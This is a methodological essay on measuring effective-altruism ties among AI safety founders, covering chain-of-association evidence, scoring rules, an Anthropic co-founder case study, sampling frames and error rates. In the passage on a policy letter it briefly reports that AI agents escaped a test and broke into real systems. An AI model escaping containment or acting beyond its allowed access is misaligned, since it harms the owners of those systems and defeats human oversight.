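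Real social circles overlap, which lowers the number. If the founder already knows 15 of each contact's 29 other acquaintances, each contact adds 14 new names, or 420 across all 30 contacts. If each new name comes up twice on average, the 420 names belong to 210 people. With the 30 direct contacts, that puts 240 people within two steps of the founder.

Well-connected people push the number back up. Suppose half the field has 10 contacts each and the other half has 50, so the average is still 30. Someone with 50 contacts is known by five times as many people as someone with 10, so five-sixths of a typical founder's contacts will have 50 contacts themselves. The average contact then knows (1/6 × 10) + (5/6 × 50) = 43.3 people, or 42.3 besides the founder. If none of these people overlapped, a founder with 30 contacts would reach 30 + (30 × 42.3), or about 1,300 people, which is more than the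 whole field.

A career in AI safety can quickly create this kind of connection. Before joining Longview, Aidan O'Gara did research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Epoch, Cornell University, AI Impacts and the Center for AI Safety, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Aidan O’Gara*. Through him, a colleague from any of those places is two steps from all the others.

An analyst who accepts chains of association needs to find only one person with an EA tie among everyone the founder can reach. Suppose 1 person in 100 has such a tie, scattered at random. The chance of finding at least one among the 240 people within two steps of the founder is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or 91 per cent, compared with 26 per cent among the founder's own 30 contacts. People with EA ties actually cluster together, which would lower both figures, but they are also far more common in AI safety than 1 in 100. Almost every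 founder would probably pass a two-step test, including those with no interest in effective altruism, so passing it provides very little evidence.

### Guilt by association and its defence

People who object to chain evidence often call it guilt by association. Wang does not accuse Hedley of any part in the FTX fraud, but readers still see his name next to Bankman-Fried's. Calling someone an effective altruist can also take the place of an argument. Who ran Adler's blogging programme has no bearing on whether governments should slow AI development. Forlini reported that critics of the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism call them a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

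There is still a serious case for using chains of association as evidence, because people who coordinate informally seldom write it down. In a field of about a thousand people, they can settle a lot in conversation, and outsiders see only the job changes, grants and board seats. Each of these may be unremarkable, but when the same few names keep appearing, a reporter has good reason to ask whether those people are working together.

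VentureBeat made a case of this kind in early 2024. Anthropic's head of information security and two RAND researchers, all with close ties to the EA community, had discussed the danger of somebody stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, until the end of 2023. These ties don't make the warning wrong, but a reader who took it for the separate judgement of experts at two unrelated institutions would have overestimated their independence.

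The same article shows why an analyst shouldn't assume everyone at RAND has the same tie. Another researcher there, Marek Posard, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor the rival movement for faster AI development was "particularly helpful".

Repeated ties are better evidence of coordination when they are independent. Hedley's positions at Longview and the Forecasting Research Institute are not fully independent, because Open Philanthropy funded both organisations. Ties through different people are more informative. Joseph Kwon, a researcher at Guidelight, previously worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*. That centre was once part of the same legal entity as the Centre for Effective Altruism. Similar histories among several more Guidelight staff would be better evidence about the organisation than Adler's fellowship.

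An analyst also needs a comparison group. If leaders of AI policy groups not involved in *Pacing the Frontier* have as many EA ties as Hedley, his ties cannot explain the letter. People without such ties sometimes reach similar conclusions. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Defense Department, co-founded Gladstone AI, which takes no philanthropic money or venture capital. He told VentureBeat that moving fast and breaking things was reckless with AI, and that defence officials had worked on the technology long before effective altruists came to Washington.

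An investigator would need records of planning to prove that the effort was *premeditated*. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July that AI agents had escaped a test and broken into real systems, and the letter appeared on 28 July. A week is a short time to gather more than a thousand signatures. The organisers may have had a draft ready, or many employees may already have been worried and signed quickly. A dated draft, messages between organisers and donors, or a grant for the campaign would help to decide between these explanations. The letter openly credited Guidelight and Encode AI, so no chain of association is needed to show that they helped to organise it. Hedley's past jobs cannot establish the disputed claim that effective altruists directed them.

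The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had made a similar leap six weeks earlier in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly taken money from two EA funds. That connects Coxon to EA through a chain of association. Goertzel also cites a report by the Capital Research Center, which investigates nonprofits, that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. The scholarship would be a direct tie, although Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

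If the report is right, Coxon had a tie to an EA donor before he worked at the large AI companies. That is relevant to how newspapers told his story, but it is not evidence that anyone else planned his resignation. To argue that someone did, Goertzel relies on the resignation's timing and on 80,000 Hours' advice to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Anybody could read and follow that advice without being part of a plan.

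## Combining the criteria into a verdict on one founder

Most founders meet some criteria and fail others. Ingrid Vale gave a conference talk and took a grant, but she never pledged and denies being an effective altruist. An analyst who wants a single verdict on her needs a rule for combining those facts, and the choice of rule may determine the verdict.

### Rules for a mixed record

The strictest rule makes one fact a necessary condition. If a founder must claim the name to count as an effective altruist, no number of grants, jobs and talks will qualify Vale. This rule is easy to check, but it has every weakness of using that fact as evidence.

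Under an any-of rule, a founder counts as linked to effective altruism if they meet at least one criterion, while a threshold rule requires several, such as three out of six. With a weighted score, criteria that are stronger evidence of a link earn more points, and a founder counts as linked if their total passes a chosen cutoff. An analyst can also replace the yes-or-no verdict with grades, such as "calls herself an effective altruist", "has held a post at an EA institution" and "knows people who have held one".

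Threshold rules suit groups whose members have no single feature in common. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called this pattern family resemblance, and his best-known example was games. Some games have no winner and some need only luck, but each resembles many others, as relatives can look alike without all sharing one feature.

Effective altruism may be a family resemblance concept. Suppose there are four features: taking the pledge, having worked at an EA organisation, having written for the EA Forum for years, and calling oneself an effective altruist. If four people each have three of these and each lack a different one, any two of them share two features, but no feature belongs to all four. Most people who know the movement would call them all effective altruists. A threshold of three features includes all four people, while requiring any particular feature would exclude one of them.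 But family resemblance doesn't determine the threshold, and someone with two of the features is a hard case.

### What each rule costs

An any-of rule, which counts a founder as linked if any one criterion is met, identifies nearly everyone with a real tie, but it also includes every criterion's false positives. Suppose an analyst uses six independent criteria, each of which wrongly flags only 10 per cent of outsiders. The chance that none of them flags a given outsider is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, so the rule wrongly flags the other 47 per cent.

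Requiring founders to meet more criteria reduces these false positives but misses more insiders. In the table, half of all founders are insiders, and each criterion also identifies half of the insiders.

| Criteria a founder must meet | Outsiders wrongly counted | Insiders correctly counted | Chance that a founder who passes is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of six | 47% | 98% | 68% |
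| At least two | 11% | 89% | 89% |
| At least three | 2% | 66% | 98% |
| All six | Almost none | 2% | Almost 100% |

In practice, the criteria are not independent. Someone who takes a job at an EA organisation because it is near home may also get a conference ticket and a forum account through the job. In the extreme case, the same 10 per cent of outsiders would meet all six criteria, and every rule in the table would flag them. That rate is much better than 47 per cent for the any-of rule, but far worse than 2 per cent for the threshold of three. Analysts who use a threshold should therefore count facts with a common cause only once.

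In a weighted score, the weight of each fact should depend on how much more common it is among insiders than among outsiders. In the 2018 survey of the movement, about 33 per cent of the people who accepted the description "effective altruist" had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, compared with 5 per cent of those who declined the description. A pledge therefore multiplies the odds that someone accepts the description by 6.6 (33 divided by 5), which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 87 per cent. The pledge probably deserves more weight than this, because the people who declined the description still subscribed to the movement's basic ideas, and pledges are presumably much rarer among AI researchers in general.

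A podcast interview that 20 per cent of insiders and 15 per cent of outsiders have given multiplies the odds of a link by only 1.3, and it would take seven independent facts of that strength to outweigh one pledge. Nobody has surveyed most of the other criteria, so an analyst who gives a conference talk two points and a grant three is usually guessing, and the total can look more precise than it is.

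### Dates and missing records

Analysts also need to state which period a verdict covers. "Ever linked" includes a founder who had a tie at any time, even one who went to a few student meetings and lost interest. "Linked at founding" counts ties that existed when the organisation started, so it is the right rule for claims about who built the field. "Linked now" is more useful for judging who might influence a company today.

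The three rules can lead to different answers about an honest founder. One forum commenter argued that people who have left effective altruism should at least acknowledge that they once belonged, and ideally explain what changed. A founder who did this would give the analyst two of the three answers at once.

A founder can have a tie that left no public record, so how much a missing record shows depends on how often real ties leave one. In the 2018 figures, 67 per cent of those who accepted the description had not pledged, compared with 95 per cent of those who declined it. If the probability of a tie was 50 per cent before the search, learning that a founder has not pledged lowers it to 41 per cent. Career advice from 80,000 Hours is much harder to detect. If only 1 in 50 insiders had a publicly known advice call, and no outsiders did, finding no record of a call would lower the probability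 from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

An analyst should record "searched and found nothing" separately from "not searched", and list the places searched. A blank spreadsheet cell could mean either, and it often ends up counted as "no" when someone adds up the column.

### The forum post's list of ties

Anthropic is a hard test for these rules because its ties to effective altruism are many and varied. The 2025 forum post that accused the company of evasion listed nine ties in response to Daniela Amodei's remarks to *Wired*, not counting two marriages the magazine had already mentioned.

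Three of the nine items concern the founders themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Giving What We Can pledge early and wrote for the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator. While he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, they shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell. Daniela Amodei recalled on a podcast that her brother had been "a very early GiveWell fan". The remaining item is the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

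The other six concern employees, investors, trustees and the company's interests:

- Amanda Askell was the 67th person to take the pledge.
- Many early and senior employees identified as effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations.
- Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn invested early.
- The members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust were Zach Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action had long received GiveWell grants.
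- The company had hired someone to work on the welfare of AI models, a subject that few people outside EA discuss.
- Its first stated value was to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run".

The list supports the post's main claim, that Anthropic as a company has strong ties to EA, but is much less useful for a verdict on one person. A reader asking whether Jared Kaplan was linked to the movement would learn only that he had made the 80 per cent promise.

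The most thorough reply separated EA as a social community from EA as a wish to do good and care about others. Its writer thought Daniela Amodei and Askell could honestly say they did not identify with the community, even though they had always had that wish. The writer argued that the pledges were more than ten years old, made when EA was a very different community, and that many early pledgers do not consider themselves effective altruists. One of them, number 46, had reportedly said that it got too stupid for him years ago. The first eighteen names on Giving What We Can's list give this argument some support, since they include Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster, development economists who were working on poverty well before the movement had a name.

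The same writer disputed the evidence about Bahl, arguing that she had worked in global health before effective altruism existed and that a charity with Catholic donors is not necessarily Catholic. The writer then found that Open Philanthropy had apparently been Evidence Action's main funder for many years, and conceded that the link was stronger than it first seemed. The Catholic comparison does not apply to Robinson, who ran the movement's central organisation.

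Another commenter compared a company that happens to be full of Mormons with one that also calls itself a Mormon company. On this view, the public sees a company as an EA organisation mostly because it describes itself as one. That is a reasonable account of public perception, but the label doesn't change how many Mormons a reporter would count at the company.

An Anthropic employee pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with EA. You therefore can't tell from someone's tie to the movement whether they support or oppose Anthropic.

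The post's author replied that even if Askell's quotation was literally accurate, it could lead someone who knew nothing about Anthropic to picture a company like Google, where employees occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. The defender answered that the *Wired* article had described the company's links to effective altruism just before the quotations, so its readers would not have got that impression.

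The list also left out Daniela Amodei's seat on GiveWell's board, the closest formal tie that any of the founders had at the time. Critics looking for her ties can miss one that GiveWell publishes, so an analyst should be wary of treating such a list as complete.

### The seven co-founders

Dario Amodei's record starts before effective altruism had a name. In June 2010, he explained to GiveWell's readers how he had chosen where to give $10,000, in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*. He was then a physics graduate student at Princeton. He had donated to organisations in the developing world since 2006, and had come across GiveWell in 2008 through an economics blog.

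Amodei narrowed the choice to two charities. Stop TB gave governments money for tuberculosis treatment, and VillageReach improved the delivery of vaccines to children. Their estimated costs per death averted were similar, but Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, which favoured Stop TB. He still chose VillageReach, because he could follow each step of its work, from the delivery of a vaccine to the injection, and saw fewer places where it could fail. He also wanted to reward careful execution, because he regarded a donation as a vote on what charity should look like. In the comments, Karnofsky and Toby Ord argued about whether published research supported his weighting of adult and infant deaths.

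This essay is better evidence of EA thinking than a name on a list, because it shows Amodei doing what MacAskill later included in his definition of EA. But Amodei had already decided to focus on health in poor countries, so he was only comparing charities within that cause, and AI was not part of the comparison.

Forum users place Amodei 43rd on the Giving What We Can pledge list. The group launched in November 2009 and had 64 members within a year, so he probably joined in that first year. Until late 2014, the pledge covered only work against global poverty. His pledge is strong evidence that he took giving seriously in his twenties, but weak evidence that effective altruism led him to AI.

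Amodei stayed in touch with people at GiveWell, which compiled notes of a conversation with him, Christiano and six others in December 2012 (GiveWell, 2012). His advisory role at Open Philanthropy and the shared house came later. Fortune (2025) also reported that he and Karnofsky had been roommates.

Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025. GiveWell's *Resolution for Board Vote* (2023) made her, already an adviser to the board, a voting director from 1 June 2023 and accepted Karnofsky's resignation. GiveWell's *Our People* still lists her as a director and calls her "a long-time GiveWell fan". A forum user who looked through the board's public records thought she was an active member and reported that she evaluates GiveWell's chief executive.

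GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, updated May 2025) also covers her role. Shah and Bahl, who then sat on Anthropic's trust, ran charities that GiveWell funded, so she took no part in board decisions about them or their organisations. Disclosures like this help analysts because they name people and roles, but they are meant to manage conflicts of interest and don't describe anyone's beliefs.

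Whether Daniela Amodei's seat on GiveWell's board counts as a tie to effective altruism depends on how the analyst classifies GiveWell. Cari Tuna also sits on the board, and GiveWell's chief executive was on Open Philanthropy's board in 2025. But when GiveWell (2022) told its board that effective altruism was attracting more attention, staff asked for advice on the "opportunities and risks" this created for GiveWell. That sounds more like an organisation discussing an outside movement than its own. Amodei worked in international development before she went into technology, so she may simply care about global poverty. Still, leaving GiveWell out would be odd, because its research has guided effective altruists' giving from the beginning.

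The evidence on Tom Brown and Jack Clark is that a forum user found their names on the pledge list, at numbers 1,214 and 4,002, but was not sure that either entry was the Anthropic founder. The doubt is reasonable. If 1 person in 20,000 is called Tom Brown, a list of 10,000 people has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one by coincidence. An analyst who had put the probability that the founder pledged at 20 per cent would then raise it only to 39 per cent after finding the name. A match for a rare name would nearly settle the question. To settle it for Brown or Clark, an analyst would need a statement from the founder himself or from Giving What We Can.

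Jared Kaplan talked with Dario Amodei about which charities do the most good, which is evidence of an early interest in the question but not of a tie to any institution. Neither the forum discussions nor GiveWell's records link Sam McCandlish or Chris Olah individually to effective altruism.

| Founder | Own statement | 10% Pledge | Post at an EA institution | Personal ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
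| Dario Amodei | Has not taken the name publicly | Yes, by about 2010 | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy | Karnofsky's former roommate and brother-in-law |
| Daniela Amodei | Does not identify with the term | None found | GiveWell director since 2023 | Married to Karnofsky |
| Tom Brown | None found | Possible match | None found | None found outside the company |
| Jack Clark | None found | Possible match | None found | None found outside the company |
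| Jared Kaplan | None found | None found | None found | Friend of Dario Amodei since their student days |
| Sam McCandlish | None found | None found | None found | None found outside the company |
| Chris Olah | None found | None found | None found | None found outside the company |

### From none to seven

Depending on the criterion, anywhere from none to all seven founders qualify. Anthropic's 2021 start date matters most when assessing Daniela Amodei's post at GiveWell.

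| Criterion | Ever | By the founding | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls themselves an effective altruist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% Pledge | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Formal tie: a post at an EA institution | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Network tie: family or household | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Network tie: any, including through a co-founder | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The zeros mean that no founder is on record as calling themselves an effective altruist. The table shows a clear refusal of the label only for Daniela Amodei, so it would be misleading to report that all seven founders deny being effective altruists.

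Dario Amodei was the only founder with a formal tie by the time Anthropic was founded, and his sister Daniela is the only one with a formal tie now. She became a voting director of GiveWell two years after Anthropic began, and was still on the board when she told *Wired* that "effective altruism" was an outdated term. Those dates don't fit the common story that founders start out close to the movement and drift away. She may have advised the board before 2021, in which case the number of founders with formal ties by the founding would be 2.

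The broadest network count includes all seven founders because the other six work with Dario Amodei. It would have included any six people who founded a company with him, so readers learn nothing new about these six from it.

Combining the criteria does not remove the disagreement. Of four criteria (self-identification, the pledge, a post, and a family or household tie), if self-identification is required, no founder counts as linked. If any one criterion is enough, the two Amodeis count, or up to four people if both possible pledge matches are correct. If two are required, both Amodeis still count, but if three are required, only Dario does. If the verdict is about links at the time of the founding, only Dario meets even two criteria, because his sister's known post came later.

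Adding a tie through a co-founder as a fifth criterion gives every founder one more point. The any-of rule then counts all seven as linked, and a threshold of three gives the same result as a threshold of two did before. An analyst who adds a criterion that every founder meets, without raising the threshold, has in effect lowered it by one, perhaps without noticing.

Several of these ties also involve Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, lived with Dario Amodei and married Daniela. If the analyst counts these as a single tie, Dario has two ties, including the pledge, and Daniela has one, so she would fail a threshold of two even under the "ever" rule. That probably undercounts her ties, since sitting on a charity evaluator's board is different from marrying its co-founder, but treating the two facts as fully independent would overcount them.

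Grades keep more of this information. Dario Amodei had a strong early tie to effective altruism, but there is little public evidence of his views since then. Daniela Amodei has a current formal tie but declines the label. Brown's and Clark's ties are unresolved. Kaplan has shown an interest in the ideas, and a search has so far found no ties for McCandlish or Olah other than through the company.

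Longterm Wiki, the partly machine-written site, gives two of the possible answers. One page lists strong EA connections for two of the seven founders, and counts Daniela Amodei's marriage as her connection. Another describes all seven as embedded in the wider EA network, and the "2/7" framing is called misleading in its change log. Neither page is good evidence about the founders, but together they show that a count can change without any new facts about the people counted.

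A count of two is defensible if it means formal ties at any time, or close personal ones. Daniela Amodei's marriage is a weak reason to include her. The GiveWell seat is a better one, but only the marriage dates from before the founding. A count of seven is also defensible if a shared workplace is enough. Readers could be misled if they took "2/7" to mean that the other five had no connection with effective altruists, or "all seven" to mean that seven effective altruists founded the company. The editor who objected to "2/7" could have kept it and added the criterion and the date beside it.

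## From verdicts on founders to a share of the field

Nobody disputes who Anthropic's seven founders are, but the founders of AI safety as a whole are much harder to identify. To say what percentage of them are EA-linked, an analyst first needs a list of organisations to count from (a sampling frame). The percentage leaves out the founders of any organisation missing from that list.

### Three lists of organisations

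In September 2025, a writer on the EA Forum who wanted to measure the field's growth published a list of 70 technical research groups and another of 45 groups working on governance, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The writer found the groups with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. The lists cover 108 different organisations, not 115, because Apart Research appears twice on the technical list and six organisations, including OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, appear on both lists.

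Some of the 108 entries have no founder in the usual sense. The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, and Meta's entry is a team inside a company. More than a dozen are university research groups, so the analyst has to decide whether a professor who takes on a few doctoral students has founded an organisation.

Only 13 of the 70 technical entries started before 2020, so a percentage based on the whole list would mostly describe people who arrived after the field had donors, conferences and careers advice. The percentage among the people who started the field could be very different.

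AI Watch, a website developed by Issa Rice, covers 152 organisations. Its data stop in May 2023, before organisations such as Transluce existed. Because the site tracks people's jobs, it also lists employers such as Smith College and George Mason University, where someone with a tie to AI safety happened to work. Of the 7,982 positions it records, 7,156 have no label for how they relate to AI safety. An analyst would have to label most of them by hand before using AI Watch as a sampling frame.

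Rice discloses that AI Watch's current funder pays mostly for updates to organisations already in the database and for adding "some new effective altruist organizations". A new company with no tie to the movement is less likely to be added, so a share of EA-linked founders computed from the database would probably be too high.

The map of the field on AISafety.com is larger and more current. Its March 2026 version has more than 250 entries, but they include blogs, podcasts, a set of flashcards, and AI companies such as DeepSeek and xAI that few people would call AI safety organisations. According to the site's *About us* page, a nonprofit maintains it with two paid staff, more than 30 volunteers and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Readers can suggest missing entries, so an organisation is more likely to appear if somebody in the AI safety community has heard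 of it.

All three lists come from people close to the field, and they miss some commercial and academic groups. The LessWrong history of AI safety funding lists five venture-backed start-ups. The forum writer's list includes three of them (Goodfire, Gray Swan and Lakera), and the map includes only Goodfire and Gray Swan. Neither includes HiddenLayer or Protect AI, although Protect AI raised more than any of the other four. The forum writer's list has a category for AI security, so the writer seems more likely to have overlooked these companies than to have decided they don't belong.

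University research is also hard to count. An academic who works on technical safety told the forum writer that a lot of safety work happens in organisations that do not call themselves AI safety organisations, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and "responsible AI" programmes in American universities. Staff at listed organisations who work on other things inflate the count, but the academic expected the missing researchers to outnumber them.

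Missing organisations distort the share only if the proportion of their founders linked to EA differs from the proportion on the list. Suppose a field has 200 founders, of whom 80 (40 per cent) are linked to EA. If a list kept by insiders includes 90 per cent of the linked founders and 60 per cent of the others, it has 72 of each, and the linked share is 50 per cent. A list that missed 28 per cent of each group would be equally incomplete but would still give 40 per cent.

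### How wide the field is

Anyone compiling a list also needs a definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad one, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation, privacy and stolen training data. They acknowledge that AI safety researchers often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, though many of them would probably agree with the broad definition if asked.

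Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad concept of AI safety would be the best one to have, because they think it would help people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Someone counting founders has a different purpose and can reasonably choose the narrow meaning, because most arguments about effective altruism and AI safety concern organisations that work on catastrophic risk. But the analyst has to state that choice. A phrase like "serious harm from AI" doesn't limit the count to catastrophic risk, since a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition software is serious for the person arrested.

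Counting AI ethics research as part of the field can more than double its size. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

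Researchers are harder to sort than papers. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent had a mixed record and only 27 per cent had a pure safety record. An analyst who wanted to exclude ethics researchers would therefore have to decide how to classify half of these authors.

Suppose that founders are divided between the narrow field and ethics in the same proportion as papers, and that 40 of the 100 founders in the narrow field are linked to EA. Widening the field to include ethics would add 124 founders. If none of them were linked to EA, the share would fall from 40 to 18 per cent, although no verdict on any founder had changed. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because papers are a poor guide to the number of founders. A professor can publish twenty papers without founding anything, and Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are the main output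 of some small nonprofits.

A narrow definition can also nearly determine the answer in advance. Campos and Schiff study the people and organisations that seek to reduce extreme risks from AI "through and with private philanthropy". That boundary is sensible for a chapter about philanthropy, but using it to sample founders would leave out government institutes and most start-ups, and keep the organisations most likely to have an EA donor. Campos and Schiff also warn that their broad descriptions of the safety and ethics communities mischaracterise many of the people in them.

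### Founders, organisations, staff and budgets

A percentage also depends on what the analyst counts. In a hypothetical field of ten organisations with three founders each, four organisations have two founders linked to EA, four have one, and two have none. Twelve of the thirty founders are therefore linked to EA.

| What the analyst counts | Linked | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 12 | 30 | 40% |
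| Organisations with any linked founder | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Organisations where most founders are linked | 4 | 10 | 40% |

A critic could correctly write that EA-linked people helped to found 80 per cent of AI safety organisations, and a defender could correctly reply that most AI safety founders have no link to EA. Both claims hold because the linked founders are spread across most of the organisations. If all twelve had been concentrated in four organisations, three in each, every row would give 40 per cent.

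Counting founders also gives more weight to organisations with large founding teams. Adding Anthropic to the list as an eleventh organisation would add seven founders. If a tie through a co-founder counts, all seven are linked, and the share of linked founders rises to 19 of 37, or 51 per cent. If a formal tie by the time of the founding is required, only Dario Amodei qualifies, and the share falls to 13 of 37, or 35 per cent. Under either rule, 9 of the 11 organisations, or 82 per cent, have at least one linked founder.

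Founders of several organisations cause a similar problem. An analyst can count each of them once, to measure how many people in the field have a tie to effective altruism, or once per organisation, to measure how often someone with a tie starts one.

Some analysts may prefer to weight organisations by size. On the forum writer's non-technical list, the European AI Office has 50 staff and AI Lab Watch has one, but a simple count gives them equal weight. In the example of ten organisations, if the eight with a linked founder employed 15 people each and the other two employed 40 each, 80 per cent of the organisations would have a linked founder, but only 120 of the 200 staff, or 60 per cent, would work at one of them.

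Staff numbers are often guesses. The forum writer listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge University, as having 25 people. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to risks from advanced AI, which would cut the figure to about six. The problem is worse for large AI companies. The forum writer counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, and an analyst who used the company's whole workforce instead would let one organisation dominate the result. Weighting by budget would skew the result even more, since a leading AI company spends far more than all the field's nonprofits together. A budget-weighted share can help show who controls the money, but it is a strange way to describe who founded the field.

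### What errors do to a percentage

Any rule for classifying founders will get some of them wrong, and those mistakes carry through to the total. Sensitivity is the share of truly linked founders that a rule counts as linked. Specificity is the share of truly unlinked founders that it leaves out. If *p* is the true share of founders who are linked, then:

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

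The first product is the linked founders whom the rule finds, and the second is the unlinked founders whom it includes by mistake.

Suppose 40 of 100 founders are truly linked, so *p* is 40 per cent. A loose rule, such as an any-of rule, might have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It identifies 36 of the 40 linked founders but also includes 12 of the 60 others, so the analyst reports 48 per cent. A strict rule with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.99 identifies only 16 linked founders and includes almost none of the others, so the analyst reports about 17 per cent. Two analysts could therefore publish figures of 48 and 17 per cent for the same founders without any arithmetic error.

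A rule can get the total right and still misclassify many individual founders. Suppose 40 out of 100 founders are linked to effective altruism. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8 finds 28 of them, misses 12, and wrongly includes 12 others. Its total is exactly 40 per cent, but it has misclassified 24 people. The correct percentage is therefore no reason to put more trust in the rule's verdict on a particular founder.

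False positives inflate the share most when real links are rare. If only 5 per cent of founders are linked, the loose rule still gives about 24 per cent, and it would give 20 per cent if none were. An analyst who uses the broad definition of AI safety, which adds hundreds of founders working on bias or privacy, and keeps a loose rule may therefore label many of them "EA-linked" when they have nothing to do with the movement.

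Analysts who know a rule's error rates can work backwards, as epidemiologists do with an imperfect medical test:

*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the loose rule's 48 per cent, this gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), which is 0.28 ÷ 0.7, or 40 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the error rates. With a specificity of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the corrected share would be 30 per cent, and with 0.9 it would be about 48 per cent. Nobody has measured these error rates for AI safety founders. Measuring them would require a group of founders whose true status was known from a better source, such as confidential answers to a precisely worded question.

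The formula also assumes that a true answer exists. There is one to whether a founder once worked at Open Philanthropy, but there may not be one to whether a founder is an effective altruist. Dahlgren weighed several considerations before answering "Technically, yes", and a reasonable person with the same history could have said no. If there is no fact for a rule to get right or wrong, the rule's sensitivity is undefined and the corrected percentage would not measure anything.

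Another assumption is that the rule works equally well on all founders. Famous founders leave more public traces than obscure ones, so a rule that relies on traces will have higher sensitivity and lower specificity for famous founders. An analyst would therefore need to apply the formula to each group separately.

### Whether two coders agree

An analyst can test whether a rule is clear enough for different people to apply it the same way, even without a true answer to compare with. Two coders classify the same founders independently and then compare their verdicts.

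The percentage of founders on whom they agree is easy to compute but can mislead, because coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure in the social sciences, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose one coder links 50 of 100 founders to EA and the other links 40. They both link the same 35 and reject the same 45, so they agree on 80. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have linked a founder 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4) and both would have rejected one 30 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 50 per cent, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

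The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two coders each link only 6 of 100 founders, and only one founder is linked by both, they agree on 90 founders but would agree on about 89 by chance. Kappa is only about 0.11, and the rule is almost useless for identifying the few founders who are linked.

One Longterm Wiki page links two of Anthropic's seven founders to EA and another links all seven, so the pages agree on two people, or 29 per cent. Because the second page links everyone, the agreement expected by chance is also 29 per cent, and kappa is 0. An analyst could have discovered from this low score that the pages used different rules.

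A high kappa shows that a rule is clear, but the rule can still be a bad one. For example, two coders who count every EA Global speaker as linked to effective altruism will agree that Elon Musk is linked because he spoke there. Disagreements about particular founders are often more useful than the score because they show which instructions were ambiguous. If one coder counts a job at the Future of Humanity Institute as an EA post and the other does not, the analyst can decide whether it counts, add the decision to the rule, and test the new version on founders neither coder has seen.

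### Six organisations coded from public records

Real records are less complete than these examples. The table below covers six organisations that study or test AI systems. METR and Apollo Research both evaluate what AI models can do, and Apollo looks especially for deception. Epoch AI researches trends in AI, and the Center for AI Safety does research, advocacy and training. Transluce builds tools for examining how models work, and Haize Labs is a company that tests models for weaknesses.

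The entries come from a small set of records: AI Watch's list of past positions, press and forum reports, and one year's grant figures. "Not found" means only that those records contain no evidence either way. The name in brackets is the founder checked, though some of these organisations had several founders.

| Organisation | Self-identification | Participation | Funding | Past EA employment or incubation |
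|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (Beth Barnes) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Borderline |
| Apollo Research (Marius Hobbhahn) | Not found | Yes, a forum post | Not found | Not found |
| Epoch AI (Tamay Besiroglu) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Borderline |
| Center for AI Safety (Dan Hendrycks) | No | Yes, an 80,000 Hours programme | Yes, Open Philanthropy | Not found |
| Transluce (Jacob Steinhardt) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Yes, Open Philanthropy |
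| Haize Labs | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| **Share with a "yes"** | 0% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| **Share if every gap were a "yes"** | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

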